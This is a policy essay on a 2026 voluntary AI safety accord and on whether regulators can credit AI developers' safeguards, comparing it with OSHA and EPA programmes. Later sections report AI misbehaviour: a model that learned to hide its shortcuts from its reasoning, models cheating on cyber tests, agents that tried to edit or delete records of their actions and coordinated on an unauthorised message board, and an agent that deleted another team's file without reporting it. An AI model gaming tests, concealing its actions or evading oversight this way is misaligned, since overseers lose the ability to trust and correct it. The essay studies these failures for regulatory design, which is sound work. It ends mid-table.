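On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised to maintain strong internal controls, monitor how well they work, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. The companies also said they would work to stop their models hacking into other systems.

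Companies can sign the accord without proving that their safeguards work, and signing earns them no exemption. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, according to *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026), but the accord provides none.

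Some of the promised measures were already in place or covered by earlier commitments, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI also made the most striking safety decision that week, halting the rollout of a new model on 28 September, before the signing, so that decision cannot be credited to the accord. Outside audits could be a real change for some signatories, but the reported terms don't specify how much an auditor may see or what a company must do about a bad result.

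*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Trump calling the agreement "a form of protection". The agreement does not protect the companies in court, where OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack. If it protects them from anything, it is probably from new laws.

### Regulating yourself to avoid a law

Economists have a theory of why companies might make such promises without any explicit reward. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that cut pollution voluntarily so that the public would not push for a stricter law. Campaigning for a law costs people time and money. They will do it only if

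benefit of the law − benefit of the voluntary measures > cost of campaigning.

Suppose a law would prevent $100 million of harm, and getting it passed would cost its supporters $30 million. If companies do nothing, supporters gain a net $70 million by campaigning. If companies voluntarily prevent a little over $70 million of harm, the law would prevent less than $30 million more, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public is then about as well off as it would have been with the law, after the cost of the campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter rule.

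Companies have to do more to forestall a campaign when campaigning becomes easier. If the campaign cost only $10 million, they would have to prevent about $90 million of harm. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence for this in toxic chemical releases across American states. Releases fell faster where conservation groups had more members, and the researchers took larger memberships as a sign of a greater threat of regulation.

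The timing of the accord fits the theory well. Its signatories included two companies whose agents had recently hacked into outside systems, and congressional elections were five weeks away. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, reported by The Straits Times, found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Such public anger makes it easier to campaign for regulation, so companies have more reason to offer something first.

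Other facts fit less well with the view that the companies were trying to prevent any law at all. Trump already opposed federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked, so a federal law was unlikely soon. State laws and the EU's rules already bound the companies and stayed in force under the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for stronger legal rules, and the accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

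The companies may have been trying to shape a future law rather than prevent one. If Congress later wrote the accord into law, the companies would face audits they had helped design and might escape stricter duties or liability. Their motives probably differed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented the accord as a start. Trump had his own motive, since he could show voters that he was acting on AI without restricting it.

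The theory also assumes that companies cut pollution and that the public can see how much. The accord offers promises, whose effect on safety is much harder to observe. If people believe a promise prevents $70 million of harm when it prevents only $20 million, they will stop campaigning and lose most of what the law would have given them. The accord had not persuaded Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. He told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

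## What did earlier programmes that traded lighter oversight for good conduct achieve?

Rewards for AI safeguards are too new to have produced much evidence. American regulators of workplace safety, pollution and data security have offered companies similar bargains, some for decades. Evaluations of these programmes show which companies joined and how well the regulator checked them, but it is much harder to establish whether the reward improved conduct.

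### Fewer inspections for safe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) started its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) in 1982. It exempts member sites from routine inspections, but still inspects them after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. Members also get public recognition, including a flag. With about 2,200 inspectors for some 8 million workplaces, OSHA hoped the exemption would let it concentrate on the most dangerous ones.

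To join, a site needs an injury rate below its industry's average and a safety management system that has been running for at least a year. It must have no open enforcement case and no wilful violation in the previous three years. Three to five reviewers then spend about four days at the site checking injury records, interviewing staff and looking for hazards. AI developers go through no comparable screening to get the benefits of signing the EU's Code of Practice.

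The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) that OSHA often failed to remove members that no longer qualified. It reviewed a random sample of 184 members' files and all 30 member sites where it knew workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008, with 32 deaths in total. OSHA let 17 of those sites stay in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one where three workers had died in separate incidents. Another site kept the top "Star" rank after inspectors found seven serious violations related to a death.

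GAO also found that 12% of members had a three-year injury or illness rate above their industry's average. One member reported 10.0 cases per 100 workers, compared with an industry average of 2.4.

OSHA replied that members' rates were typically about 50% below their industries' averages, but members report these rates themselves. GAO compared sampled sites' reports with OSHA reviewers' findings where it could, and the two differed 35% of the time. Some employees told GAO that managers used the injury requirement to press workers not to report injuries. OSHA had also paid the polling company Gallup to evaluate the scheme, but only 34% of members completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers.

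The deaths are good evidence of poor follow-up, but they don't show that member sites were unusually dangerous. GAO's figures on the number and size of sites imply that the federally run part of VPP covered around 500,000 workers in a typical year. Member sites therefore had about one death a year per 100,000 workers, perhaps a quarter of the national rate. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes dangerous jobs that are rare at member sites.

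Three months after GAO's report, OSHA ordered its regional offices to improve their oversight (Barab 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, by Coglianese and Nash, reports that the Labor Department's inspector general still found 157 members, or 9%, with above-average injury rates in 2013. Members could keep their status for five or six years with such rates. Of the 1,421 sites that had left VPP by 2015, OSHA had expelled 31 and asked another 13 to leave because of their injury rates.

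OSHA wanted more members, which helps explain its leniency. It originally expected only a few sites to qualify for Star status, but in 2002 its head announced a goal of 8,000 members, a tenfold increase. Headquarters then gave regional offices recruitment targets.

OSHA also loosened the injury test by letting a site compare its three-year average with the industry's average rate for any of the past three years. In the petroleum industry, that rate was 2.5 in 1999, 3.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in 2001. A refinery with a three-year average of 3.6 could have passed, even though this was more than twice the industry's latest rate.

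### Why a good record among members proves little

Even if every injury report were accurate, OSHA's 50% figure would not show that VPP made workplaces safer, because of selection bias. Safe workplaces find it easier to join and OSHA rejects some of the others, so members differ from non-members before the programme affects them.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 factories of equal size. Half are careful and have 2 injuries per 100 workers each year, while the other half are careless and have 6. The industry average is 4. If 100 careful factories join a programme, its members will have an injury rate 50% below the average, even if the programme prevents no injuries.

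A fairer study would compare the members with the 400 careful factories that stayed out. In this example, both groups have a rate of 2, so the apparent benefit disappears. But researchers can't always tell which factories are careful, and those that join may differ in ways that databases don't record, such as having a new manager who takes safety seriously.

The most reliable solution is to choose participants at random from the qualified applicants and compare them with those not chosen. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat did something similar when they randomly assigned new rules for pollution auditors. None of the four programmes described here chose participants at random.

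### Recognition for cleaner factories

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) modelled its National Environmental Performance Track on VPP and ran it from 2000 to 2009. The programme offered facilities public recognition, a low priority for routine inspections, less frequent reporting on some air pollution, and permission to store hazardous waste for longer. An applicant needed an environmental management system, a good compliance record and a plan for informing its neighbours. It also had to choose two to four goals that went beyond the law and pursue them for three years. The EPA accepted about 75% of applicants.

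For *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), the EPA's Office of Inspector General examined 40 randomly chosen members of the Performance Track programme. Of the 30 that had completed a three-year cycle, only two had met all their goals, and the rest had most commonly met half. The EPA had encouraged members to set goals they might miss, so these results are better than they sound. The 40 facilities improved on their starting points by an average of 16%, though five got worse. Members reported only on the goals they had chosen, so a facility could cut its water use and pollute the air more without the increase appearing in its reports.

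The EPA Office of Inspector General also compared the sample with other facilities in the same industries. Among the 35 that inspectors had visited, 22 did better than their industry's average on every measure of compliance, and 13 did worse on at least one. The EPA had no inspection record for the other five, two of them chemical plants. Of the 27 facilities that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than average. Across the whole programme, the EPA had collected about $6 million in penalties from 40 members over five years, but by August 2006 it had not asked any member to leave because of violations.

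*Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) gives a more sceptical account. It draws on membership data, a review of the EPA's screening process, five sets of case studies comparing members with similar non-members, and a survey of a large number of facilities. It found little evidence that members outperformed similar facilities. Members stood out mainly because they valued government recognition and sought contact with officials and local people. Managers said joining was easy because they already did many of the things the programme required. Much of what these facilities received was therefore credit for existing practices.

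The two studies are compatible, though the inspector general's findings seem more favourable. Most members did better than their industry's average, but so did similar facilities that had not joined, like the careful factories in the example above. There were only a few case studies, however, so they could have missed a modest effect.

Performance Track was also a poor test of lighter inspection, because states carry out most environmental inspections in America. According to an EPA chart, which the agency later called incomplete, only 11 of 57 states and territories gave members a lower priority for inspection. Many members received little except praise. A federal credit for AI developers could have the same problem if California, New York and Illinois kept enforcing their own laws in full.

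In December 2008 Lisa Jackson, who was about to become head of the EPA, called Performance Track "just one of those window-dressing programs that has little value". She closed it the following spring, when it had 547 members.

### Why bigger rewards attracted fewer companies

The EPA repeatedly added benefits to Performance Track, hoping to attract more members. Coglianese and Nash think this could not have worked. They rated 29 of the agency's voluntary programmes by how hard they were to join and how much they offered. Programmes with large rewards had strict entry tests, and those with strict tests tended to have few members. The table shows three of the 29 programmes and an earlier programme, Project XL.

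| Programme | What it took to join | Reward | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| SunWise | A short form | Information about protection from the sun | About 13,000 |
| Performance Track | A 29-page application and screening | Recognition, fewer inspections, some lighter rules | 547 |
| Project XL | Long negotiations and a special rule for the site | Exemptions from existing rules | About 50 |
| Sustainable Futures | Days of training and changes to product design | Faster relief from chemical testing rules | 8 |

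Their explanation is that officials and companies value the reward differently. An agency that reduces oversight takes the blame if a member turns out to be undeserving, so it screens applicants more strictly when the reward is larger. Companies see a modest saving that does not justify the extra work.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Only three of the 29 programmes had strict entry tests. SunWise recruited schools, and there are far more schools than companies that design new chemicals, so its membership would have been larger in any case. Coglianese and Nash acknowledge that they could not adjust for such differences.

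An AI credit might avoid the problem if it were valuable enough. For a developer like Pennick, protection from lawsuits could be worth far more than a fast permit is to a factory. But officials would also have more reason to be cautious, because they would be blamed for far worse failures, so they might set a test that hardly anybody could pass.

### Smaller fines for companies that confess

Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation, promptly tells the agency and corrects it receives a smaller punitive fine. The policy rewards these steps rather than a good overall record. The Texas AI law offers developers a similar deal.

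In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that facilities that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. They also found that regulators treated self-reporting as a sign of effective self-policing and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. They concluded that the self-reporters deserved the lighter scrutiny.

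In an earlier version of the study, from 2008, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution. But they found strong evidence of this only among facilities with clean records, so a regulator would be making a mistake if it relaxed its scrutiny of every company that reported its own violations.

These results are the best evidence from the four programmes that conduct can improve under lighter oversight, but they don't show that the smaller fines caused the improvement. Companies choose whether to report their violations, and a new manager might both report old ones and clean up the plant. The compliance results are especially hard to interpret, because inspectors who visit less often will find fewer violations even if conduct hasn't changed. The fall in toxic pollution events is more convincing,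 since it doesn't depend on inspectors catching a violation.

Companies also seem to disclose mostly minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor, and more likely to be a failure to report something. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* found a similar pattern when it compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had broken environmental law in the same period without using it. Large companies were more likely to disclose violations, and they did so more for reporting failures than for illegal emissions.

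These results could mean that companies hide their worst violations, or that internal audits are better at finding missing paperwork than serious violations. Either way, the number of violations companies report is a poor measure of a programme's success. An AI developer could report that it filed a document late without disclosing that a filter had failed.

Researchers disagree about whether enforcement leads companies to report their own violations. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increase use of the policy, but Short and Toffel found that companies take part only when regulators put substantial effort into enforcement. If Short and Toffel are right, a regulator that rewards disclosure with fewer inspections could reduce the fear of enforcement that led companies to disclose.

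### Credit for recognised cybersecurity

Ohio, where legislators have proposed a legal presumption for AI developers, has offered a stronger reward for good cybersecurity since November 2018. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* explains that a company sued by customers after hackers steal their personal data can defeat some of the claims if, at the time of the breach, it maintained and followed a security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. These frameworks include NIST standards and the rules that already bind health and financial companies (Goering Center, *Ohio's new data protection act*, 2019), so a hospital could earn the defence by following rules it already had to follow.

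Ohio's law relies on incentives instead of punishment (Burgess, *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, 2018), and a company that does nothing faces no new penalty. But Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* points out that many of the frameworks have no standard certification process, so a company claiming the defence may struggle to prove that it conformed. It has to pay for compliance first and learns only in court whether it qualifies. Leaving that decision to a court protects victims better than the first version of California's SB 813, under which a private certificate would have settled whether a company qualified, but it makes the reward less certain.

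In *Public Law 116-321* (2021), the U.S. Congress offered a milder reward to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle health data for them. According to Levi and McDonald-McClure's *HITECH Act Amendment*, the health department must consider whether an organisation had recognised security practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. If so, the department may reduce a fine, shorten an audit or accept a lighter remedy. Under the U.S. Code, the law does not limit the department's power to enforce its security rule, and organisations incur no liability for declining to take part.

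The 12-month condition stops an organisation from adopting good practices the day after a breach and claiming credit for them. However, the department was slow to explain what would count. McGuireWoods' *OCR Seeks Input on Recognized Security Practices* reports that more than a year after the law passed, the department was asking the public how organisations put such practices into effect. *HHS releases video documenting recognized HIPAA security practices* (2022), from the American Hospital Association, which had lobbied for the law, reports that the department released a video on the necessary evidence at the end of October 2022. An organisation that waited for the video before starting could not have qualified until late 2023, almost three years after Congress offered the reward.

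Evidence that either law increased spending on security is hard to find. Comparing spending before and after the laws passed would not settle the question, because companies everywhere had other reasons to spend more as cyberattacks grew. Comparing Ohio companies with those in neighbouring states would be better, but Ohio's defence covers only claims in Ohio courts or under Ohio law. A national retailer would gain little from that defence and might not change its plans, even if a stronger federal version would have persuaded it to.

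### What carries over to AI

How a regulator measures safety would matter as much for AI as it did for OSHA. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs rewarded low injury rates, and some workers felt pressure not to report injuries. If credit depended on having few incidents, an AI developer could protect its status by looking less hard for misuse. The EPA's Audit Policy avoids this problem by rewarding companies for reporting violations. An AI regulator could do the same, though developers would probably report mostly small failures unless the regulator also looked for large ones.

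Regulators would probably be even more reluctant to expel members in AI. OSHA rarely removed even factories that few people had heard of, whereas withdrawing credit from OpenAI or Google would be a major political event. A legislature could make the decision easier by suspending credit automatically after a serious incident. OSHA eventually moved in this direction, and by December 2015 its website listed eight members as inactive while it investigated a death or catastrophe.

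One of the main arguments for VPP is that OSHA cannot inspect all 8 million workplaces, so leaving a safe site alone frees inspectors for a more dangerous one. This argument is much weaker for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could examine all of them every year if it could hire enough experts. Exempting the three most careful developers would save some of those experts' time, but the regulator would know less about three of the most capable models in the world.

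The small number of developers also makes a programme very hard to evaluate. Suppose five developers hold credit and five do not, and the credit halves a developer's yearly chance of a severe incident, from 4% to 2%. Over ten years, the regulator would expect one incident in the first group and two in the second. But about four times in ten, the developers with credit would have at least as many incidents as the others by chance, so the regulator could not tell from the incident record that the credit had halved the risk.

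Review periods would also have to change. OSHA re-examines Star sites every three to five years, which may be reasonable for a chemical plant that uses the same equipment throughout. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, and attackers may find new ways around its filters within days. The 12-month rule for health data could still work for a company's general practices, such as employing people to attack its own models, but a filter built for a new model could not meet it.

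Finally, OSHA had some room for error. It could see a member's injury rate rising and step in, though it often failed to. The 32 deaths that GAO counted took place at 30 sites over more than five years, whereas a single catastrophe of the kind SB 53 covers could kill more people than that. A developer with a weak filter might have a perfect record until the first such incident, so the regulator would have to judge the filter before anyone had defeated it.

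## Can a regulator tell an effective safeguard from one that only looks effective?

A filter that nobody has defeated may be strong, or nobody may have tried hard enough to defeat it. A regulator that grants credit before release has to tell these cases apart, and developers can mislead it. Some may present weak safeguards as strong ones to win the credit, which is called safety-washing. Others will sincerely report that their safeguards work, based on tests that can't show whether they do. A large fine might deter safety-washing, but it can't help developers recognize that their tests are inadequate.

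### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer can safety-wash without saying anything false, by reporting an accurate score on a test that sounds as if it measures safety but mostly measures something else. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigates how many safety benchmarks have this problem.

Ren and colleagues first gave 26 chat models a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine the results into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable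 models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. They treated anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
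| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Many also correlated with training compute, at 83% for TruthfulQA. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model. If a regulator gave credit for that score, it would tend to lighten the duties of the developers with the largest models, which is nearly the opposite of what a compute threshold does.

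The lower rows are more encouraging for supporters of credit. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, did not come automatically with greater capability, so a developer would have to work for a good score. A low correlation with capability rules out one way of getting a misleading result, but as Ren and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

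They also argue that companies report scores driven by capability as safety progress in order to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure. They did not measure this motive, but they give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias benchmark that the benchmark's designers intended only as a comparison. Scores on that part had a 77% correlation with capability. Lighter regulation for demonstrated safeguards would give companies another reason to choose tests that make them look safe.

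The models in the study are now very old, and developers have since put much more work into safeguards. Newer results still suggest that capability and resistance to misuse are separate. The security startup Gray Swan publishes safety tests of new models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its November 2026 reports, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both recent models from leading developers. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but a regulator that judged them by capability alone would miss this difference.

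### Promises that outsiders can't check

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

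Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 scored zero and nobody met more than two of the three criteria.)

These scores do not measure how many promises companies broke. Most of the commitments didn't oblige companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its security in detail, so one that scored zero on security might have had excellent protection. Other scores were too generous. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, largely because companies that made no such products passed automatically.

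The two people scoring each question initially agreed only 76% of the time, even with the same kind of evidence. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. Certifiers who relied on documents to award a credit worth $20 million would have similar disagreements, and developers would have lawyers to argue their side.

Some promises are precise but still hard to check at the time. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team, but later gave the team only 1% to 2%. A regulator with access to the company's records could have spotted the shortfall, while customers could see only the promise.

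Developers publish more than they used to. In April 2025, Google released a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model itself, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers outside testing, resistance to jailbreaks and whether the model deliberately underperformed. Readers still have to trust that Google's results are accurate and complete, but they have far more claims to test.

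### What happened when training penalised the visible sign

Google's disclosures include one of the clearest examples of an indicator improving while the underlying behaviour got worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, the working it produces before its answer. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, in which a model scores highly without doing the task properly.

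*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, so anyone reading it would have thought the model was improving. But features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

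Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, matching the 26% increase. The number it admitted to would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number it did not admit to would have risen from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in admissions. But this was one small run and not part of any model that Google released, so other models might respond more or less strongly.

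If credit had depended on how rarely a model discussed cheating, Google could have earned it through a mistake that made the model harder to supervise, even though nobody there was trying to fool a regulator. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic had already warned that a model's written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to what it is doing. Google now avoids penalising the reasoning so that it remains useful as evidence.

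Regulators could follow the same principle by collecting some indicators without rewarding them. The number of incidents a developer reports is an obvious candidate, given the pressure some workers felt under OSHA's injury test. The principle has limits because a regulator would eventually have to act on an alarming indicator, and developers would know that. Rewards also affect what developers publish. If Google had been seeking credit, it would have had a reason not to disclose its failed training run.

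Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A monitor that earned regulatory credit this year might therefore catch less when the developer uses it on next year's model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

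Sometimes the right test doesn't exist yet. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model can. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because researchers had not yet built the benchmark that measures this ability.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose evaluators send a filter n dangerous requests and it stops all of them. If the filter's true failure rate is q, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so the evaluators can be 95% confident that

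failure rate < 3/n.

Even if Pennick's filter stops all 1,000 test requests, its true failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To show that the failure rate was below 1 in 100,000, evaluators would need to test 300,000 requests without a failure.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the trials are independent. The 1,000 requests might consist of 20 basic techniques, each reworded 50 times. If a filter that stops one version of a technique nearly always stops the others, the evaluators have learned little more than they would from 20 trials, and the bound rises to about 15%. The formula also covers only the kinds of attack in the test, so a filter can do well for months and then fail suddenly when someone finds a new technique.

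Models can also spoil a test by cheating on it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Without any warning against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the task only 26.1% of the time. Cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes. Earlier audits of similar tests found far less cheating, including one by NIST that found it in 0.3% of logs. Strict warnings reduced cheating overall but did not stop it, and in four models they increased it.

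In this case the cheating made the models look better at hacking, so a regulator would have overestimated the danger. A regulator could just as easily underestimate the danger. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they looked for ways to edit or delete the records of their actions, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check those records. An auditor who relies on such records needs copies that the model can't alter.

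### What the mistakes would cost

Imperfect tests produce more bad certificates than their error rates suggest. Suppose 100 developers apply for lighter regulation and 40 of them have effective safeguards. The test passes 90% of those 40 and 30% of the other 60. It therefore issues 36 certificates to developers that deserve them and 18 to developers that don't, so one in three certificates is wrong.

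The certificate is still informative, since an applicant had a 40% chance of having effective safeguards before the test and a certified one has a 67% chance. But its reliability depends heavily on the share of applicants whose safeguards are effective. If only 10 of the 100 had effective safeguards, the same test would lead to 9 deserved certificates and 27 undeserved ones, so three-quarters would be wrong.

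Requiring a second test with the same error rates would help if the two tests made independent mistakes. About 32 good applicants and 5 bad ones would pass both, so roughly one certificate in seven would be wrong. The second test would also turn away about four more good applicants. But if both tests overlooked the same attacks, the second would add expense and screen out few additional bad applicants.

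The earlier example of four firms and a $20 million credit shows how quickly wrong certificates can wipe out the benefit. If every firm is honest, A and B upgrade, A, B and D receive credit, and harm falls by $55 million a year. Now suppose B fakes its safeguards instead of spending $15 million on real ones. A's upgrade still averts $50 million of harm, but all three credits still add $15 million each:

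50 − 3 × 15 = $5 million.

If C also fakes its safeguards, a fourth firm gets lighter obligations and the programme does more harm than good:

50 − 4 × 15 = −$10 million.

B's deception costs $50 million, while C's costs only $15 million because C would never have upgraded anyway. A regulator with few investigators should therefore worry most about firms that could afford real safeguards but find it cheaper to imitate them.

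### Letting evaluators inside

A regulator could respond by giving evaluators much better access. Evaluators who have only a model's public version can try to break its filters, but they can't see test results the developer chose not to report, as an evaluator inside the company could. Without that access, a developer can run many tests and publish only the best result. A filter that fails 0.3% of the time has only a 5% chance of stopping all of 1,000 independent requests, but if the developer repeats the test 20 times, it has about a 64% chance of getting at least one perfect result.

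Leading developers have begun to allow this sort of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

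METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack gives some idea of what access can achieve. Two METR staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free computing credits, though METR took no payment. The team found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that 700 had joined the attack. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this from Hugging Face's side.

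OpenAI also controlled much of the investigation. It set the dates that METR could examine, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was out of scope. The first visit lasted only two days. After METR drafted its early reports and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided fuller records. This reflects well on OpenAI, but a regulator deciding whether to reduce a company's duties shouldn't have to rely on that company to invite it back.

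Anthropic has proposed making some of this access a legal requirement. Under its proposal, quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 813, evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and get answers to reasonable questions. They would then publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the developer's main claims. Government or pooled funding would help evaluators stay independent, since they may be reluctant to fail a developer that chooses and pays them. Illinois's compulsory audits will also give auditors access to the materials they reasonably need, but the auditors will mainly check whether the developer has complied with the law, which it could do fully even if its filter doesn't work.

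Better access is a strong answer to safety-washing because developers would find it much harder to hide bad results from someone who can read the logs. It helps less with honest mistakes. METR's staff can find out which attacks Anthropic tried and failed to stop, but the files won't include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Testing in public

Public competitions help with that problem by recruiting many more attackers. Gray Swan ran one from 16 to 27 November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3% against the strongest model to 11.4% against the weakest, and 1,179 participants broke at least one model. Thousands of people competing for prize money will think of attacks that a small team would miss, so their attempts test a safeguard better than the same number of variations on 20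 known techniques.

Gray Swan keeps the questions in its regular benchmarks private so they stay out of models' training data. This makes it harder for a developer to prepare for the exact test, but also harder for others to check the questions.

The tests can distinguish between models that look similar from the outside. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that put AI agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. That agent would have passed a test that checked only whether there was more free space.

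Arbel thinks public rankings could motivate developers because the prestige of topping a leaderboard requires technical achievement that a laboratory can't consistently fake. But the choice of test matters more than whether the results are public. His argument is probably right for a test like Gray Swan's, but it would be wrong for a leaderboard based on TruthfulQA, which a developer could climb by building a larger model.

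Public tests also miss safeguards that only work over time. Gray Swan's misuse benchmarks measure the chance that a single attempt will succeed. At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who could keep trying would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts. But a developer that monitors accounts might ban the attacker after five, so its protection could be better than its score. Outsiders also can't test how well a company protects its models from theft. Public results could therefore support a decision about credit, but a regulator would need inside access as well.

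### Reporting failures after release

Since testing can't rule out a failure, regulators need to hear about failures quickly when they happen. Suppose Pennick's filter passes a test of 1,000 requests without an error but really fails 0.3% of the time. If it receives 10,000 dangerous requests a month, about 30 will get through. A month of ordinary use can therefore reveal a weakness that the test missed. But the filter won't flag what it failed to recognise, so Pennick would need to review a sample of the traffic that the filter let through.

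Credit should therefore never excuse a developer from incident reporting. Developers who receive credit might even need to report more, because a law that requires reports only after serious harm will miss most of the failures that could have served as a warning. A regulator could ask them to report any successful attack on a safeguard that earned them credit, even if nobody was hurt.

Developers would have a reason not to report safeguard failures, because they might lose the credit. The regulator could reduce this temptation by treating failures that developers promptly report and fix more leniently than those they conceal, as the EPA's Audit Policy does. This would work only if developers thought they might be caught concealing a failure.

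### When faking pays

A developer that fakes its safeguards takes a gamble. Let G be the value of the credit, p the chance that the regulator catches it, and F the fine. If the regulator doesn't catch it, the developer gains G. If the regulator does, the developer loses the credit and pays F. Assuming that faking costs nothing, it is unprofitable on average only if

F > G(1 − p)/p.

If a credit is worth $20 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the fine has to exceed $180 million. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, a fine of $20 million is enough. At 1%, the fine would have to be almost $2 billion.

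Most existing fines are far too small to deter a developer from faking safeguards for a $20 million credit, although legislators did not design them for that purpose. The table shows how likely detection would have to be before the highest fine for a single violation made faking unprofitable.

| Law | Highest fine | Necessary chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
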